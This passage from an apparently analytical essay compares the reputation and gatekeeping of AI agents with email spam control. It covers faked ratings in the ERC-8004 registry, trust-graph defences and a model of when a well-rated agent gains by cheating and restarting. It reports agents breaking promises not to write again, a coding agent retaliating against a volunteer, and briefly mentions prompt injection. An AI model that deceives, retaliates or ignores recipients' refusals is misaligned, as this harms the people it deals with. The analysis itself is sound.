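Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from a common source. A platform might fund accounts for unrelated users, so a common source doesn't prove coordination. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving the same scores and labels, as a program would.

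Later counts show the same concentration. Shen, Zhang and colleagues' *Web3 × AI Agents* (2025), since revised with data to 1 September 2026, found 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains. All 505,567 ratings came from 21,872 accounts, and a single account had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. Registrations on BNB Smart Chain had more than tripled since Xiong and colleagues' count in May, yet ratings there had grown by fewer than 200. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covers 26 networks, also found that the number of registrations was a poor guide to how much people used the ratings.

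Gmail bases its reputation scores on clicks from people who have received a sender's mail. ERC-8004 collects opinions from anyone who can pay a fraction of a cent, so its ratings resemble blocklists built on user reports, such as SpamCop. ERC-8004's ratings are easier to abuse because reviewers don't need to have dealt with the agent.

### Making ratings harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of payment. Proof of payment is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can pay themselves. Shen and colleagues describe a day in December 2025 when someone sent $9,997 through an agent payment system and repeatedly split it in half. At least 42% of that day's volume was the same money passing from account to account. Every transfer was a real payment, so each could have served as proof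 for a positive review.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each buyer a separate set of ratings. A provider scores well with a buyer if chains of past payments connect it to providers in that buyer's trusted network. A thousand fake customers who pay only one another have no such connection. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that compares buyers with similar habits.

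*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the possible loss from cheating. Each agent sets a dollar limit on its trust in each contact, and a payment goes through only along chains of contacts with enough unused trust. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 in trust to a cheat, the cheat can put at most $20 of their money at risk at any time, however many false identities it creates. Good feedback frees the trust for another payment, and bad feedback uses it up permanently. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of this check at 4 to 21 cents for common payments. The median payment in Shen and colleagues' data was about an eighth of a cent, so the check would make sense only for much larger purchases.

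Both designs put newcomers at a disadvantage. A provider that nobody has paid has no connections in *Anduin*, and in *AgentValve* it must pay a fee to one of a few founding agents to get its first connection. Programmers face the same problem when someone must vouch for them before an open-source project's maintainers will look at their code.

### When a good reputation is worth abandoning

Even accurate ratings may not keep an agent honest. Friedman and Resnick showed that where new names are easy to get, newcomers must put up with poor treatment. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) found a danger among agents with the best reputations.

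In their model, a better reputation brings an agent more business. Customers entrust the agent with value *v* in each round. An honest agent keeps a share *f* of that value as its fee. A dishonest one can take a larger share, *θ*, once, and then has to start again under a new name. The factor *β* measures patience. If it is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

Staying honest is worth fv + βfv + β²fv and so on, which adds up to fv/(1 − β). If restarting costs *R* and a new name attracts business worth only *w* per round, cheating once and then behaving is worth

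θv − R + βfw/(1 − β)

An extra dollar of business therefore adds θ to the value of cheating and f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty. The main condition is that θ is greater than f/(1 − β). When it holds, the temptation to cheat grows as the agent's reputation improves.

Gatta and colleagues give an example in which the fee is 6% and a cheat can take 70%. Suppose the most trusted agent handles $1,000 a round, restarting costs $50, a new name attracts $10 a round, and β is 0.9.

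| Business per round | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120 | $95 |
| $446 | $268 | $268 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |

The agent with $200 of business stays honest, but the one with $1,000 cheats. If β is 0.95 instead, honesty is worth $1,200 to the larger agent and cheating only about $661, so it has no reason to cheat.

A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats also helps. If the agent must put up 10% of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs 3% of the deposit each round, honesty is worth $570 to the largest agent and cheating $555. But the deposit also makes honest work less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents then put less effort into quality. Before anyone can take an agent's deposit, somebody must also decide whether it cheated.

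These figures are illustrative, and the formula assumes that reputations change very slowly, so an agent that restarts stays small. If it could rebuild its reputation quickly, cheating would be more profitable. The model still explains why reputation may work less well for agents than it did for email. A trusted newsletter earns little from sending one batch of spam and loses its place in the inbox, whereas an agent that holds its customers' money can take most of it at once.

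### Five conditions that email met

Email receivers could discipline bulk senders because refusing mail took few resources and came before the harm, senders needed time or money to replace their identities, and large receivers pooled complaints. Sending platforms also suffered when their customers misbehaved, and someone could sometimes correct a receiver's mistakes. The table compares agents that do four kinds of work.

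| | Write to strangers | Browse websites | Buy or sell | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap refusal before the harm | Mostly | If the site recognises the agent | With escrow or small payments | Rarely |
| Identity costly to replace | Partly | If the agent identifies itself | With bank accounts, not in open registries | If a known person or firm must sign |
| Pooled complaints | At large providers | At companies such as Cloudflare | In card networks and marketplaces | Hardly at all |
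| Intermediary suffers for its customers | If agents share a platform's domain | If a known company runs the agent | Yes, if it is a bank | Not yet |
| Someone can correct the judge | Weakly | The site's owner can | Partly | Courts, slowly |

An unwanted email does most of its harm when somebody reads it, so a server that refuses it before then prevents nearly all of that harm. Websites have less room for error, since a single false form can mislead an investigator. A customer who pays an agent in advance gives up the money before there is any work to refuse. Gatta and colleagues describe a proposed escrow standard that holds the money until an evaluator accepts the work. Escrow gives the customer a chance to refuse, but it can't help a supplier whose agent reveals the supplier's lowest acceptable price during a negotiation, because the other side still knows the price even if the supplier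 walks away.

**Identity.** Agents that write can replace a domain nearly as easily as spammers could. An agent that browses under the name of an ordinary browser has no identity to lose. Sellers who take card payments, however, would have to replace a bank account, which spammers found hard. Registries such as ERC-8004 deliberately removed that obstacle so that anyone could join. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make penalties follow an identity from one blockchain to another, but an owner could presumably still register a new identity.

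**Complaints.** Gmail can combine evidence from many recipients, and Cloudflare from many websites, but nobody has comparable evidence about negotiations. Each counterparty sees one deal, may have promised to keep it confidential, and often can't tell that the agent misled it. If an agent kept the same ID across platforms, counterparties could compare their experiences with it, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to collect the reports.

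**Intermediaries.** Receivers could put pressure on iLands, whose agents shared one domain, but they have no such power over Google when people let agents use their Gmail accounts. The companies that make the AI models are even harder to pressure, because a shop usually can't tell which model an agent runs on. It therefore can't hold a company responsible by refusing agents that run on its model.

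**Correction.** Email met this condition poorly, especially for small senders. Negotiation meets it better than it meets the others, because a court can hear a contract dispute if the parties are known. In ERC-8004, anyone can reply to a rating, but only the reviewer can withdraw it, even if it is false.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents that one organisation runs, agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet. The distinction applies to all four kinds of work. A marketplace with common rules can check identities, pool complaints and expel members, so it can meet most of the five conditions for any kind of work. On the open internet, a company that deploys agents loses control over much of what happens to them. Email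 began in the same position, and receivers built the missing controls themselves.

### Refusing contact and changing conduct

Refusal may only move bad behaviour elsewhere, as when the spammers who lost McColo found other hosts. An agent that one shop refuses can go to the next, or retaliate, as the coding agent MJ Rathbun did against a volunteer.

Refusing mail did, however, change the behavior of lawful senders a great deal. Companies now follow rules stricter than American law because they want Gmail to deliver their messages. Chan and colleagues hope that counterparties will have the same effect by choosing which agents to deal with. Developers could respond faster than bulk mailers did because they can give every agent a new instruction at once, as AI Village's operators did after Rob Pike complained.

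But senders mostly improved what receivers could measure. Gmail can count complaints, so senders try to avoid them. It can't see whether a sender bought its address list, and some senders still buy them. A shop can likewise tell whether an agent signs its requests and pays its bills, but not whether it passes on private information or deceives someone else. Refusing access can therefore improve the visible conduct of companies that need to come back, but it does little to restrain an owner who needs access only once, such as the cheat in Gatta and colleagues' model.

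### Senders that can read the rules

An AI agent can follow a recipient's posted rules, as two iLands agents reportedly did, and those rules can be subtle. For example, a writer could post a notice that invites agents to report factual errors but forbids them to offer services. An agent could follow that rule without extra work for the writer, though it would be hard to enforce with a spam filter. On this view, agents should be easier to govern than any earlier kind of automated sender.

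The opposing argument is that spammers understood the rules too. They knew people didn't want their mail and sent it because it paid. An agent works for its principal, who may care more about getting customers than about being polite. Other iLands agents promised not to write again and then did. Even a cooperative agent can misapply a rule that requires judgement, as AI Village's agents did.

Posted rules also conflict with security. Attackers hide instructions in web pages to take control of agents that read them, a method called prompt injection. Developers therefore have good reason to make agents distrust instructions on strangers' pages, including recipients' notices. But an agent that ignores every notice to avoid being hijacked can't respect recipients' wishes. An agreed place and format for refusals, like robots.txt, would reduce the problem, because an attacker gains little from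 a notice that can only tell an agent to leave.

Agents are easier to govern than spammers when their developers want them to respect recipients' rules, but an agent's ability to read the rules does not make its developer want this. The rules that email receivers enforced on their own servers worked whether or not the sender cared about them, and recipients will still need such rules for agents whose developers do not want them to comply.

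### Whom the gatekeepers represent

Lessig and Post disagreed over whether private blocklists should set rules for other people's mail. The question is harder for agents, because a gatekeeper can now block an agent from acting for the person who chose it. Amazon, for example, tried to keep Comet out even when Amazon customers had sent it.

The case for gatekeepers is that nobody can investigate every agent that contacts them. A large provider learns from all its users' complaints, and it loses customers if it lets in too much fraud or blocks too much wanted mail. When the Republican National Committee sued Google, the appeals court treated filtering as a service to Gmail's users, and most of those users would probably agree, at least about fraud.

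They have less reason to agree where the gatekeeper has its own commercial interest, as Amazon and Cloudflare do. A gatekeeper can also fail its users without one. In the 2020 test of campaign mail, Outlook kept filtering messages that the accounts had signed up for, even after the researchers moved them back to the inbox.

People could also have gatekeepers of their own, as Paul Graham wanted for spam and Rob Tow already has. A personal agent could read each approach and apply its owner's instructions. *Anduin* calculates ratings separately for each buyer. Personal gatekeepers would give recipients more say than a single score for everyone, but they would have less evidence to use, because one person has far fewer dealings to learn from than Gmail does. Most people would probably use whatever agent their mailbox provider supplied and keep its default settings, so the provider would still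 make most of the decisions.
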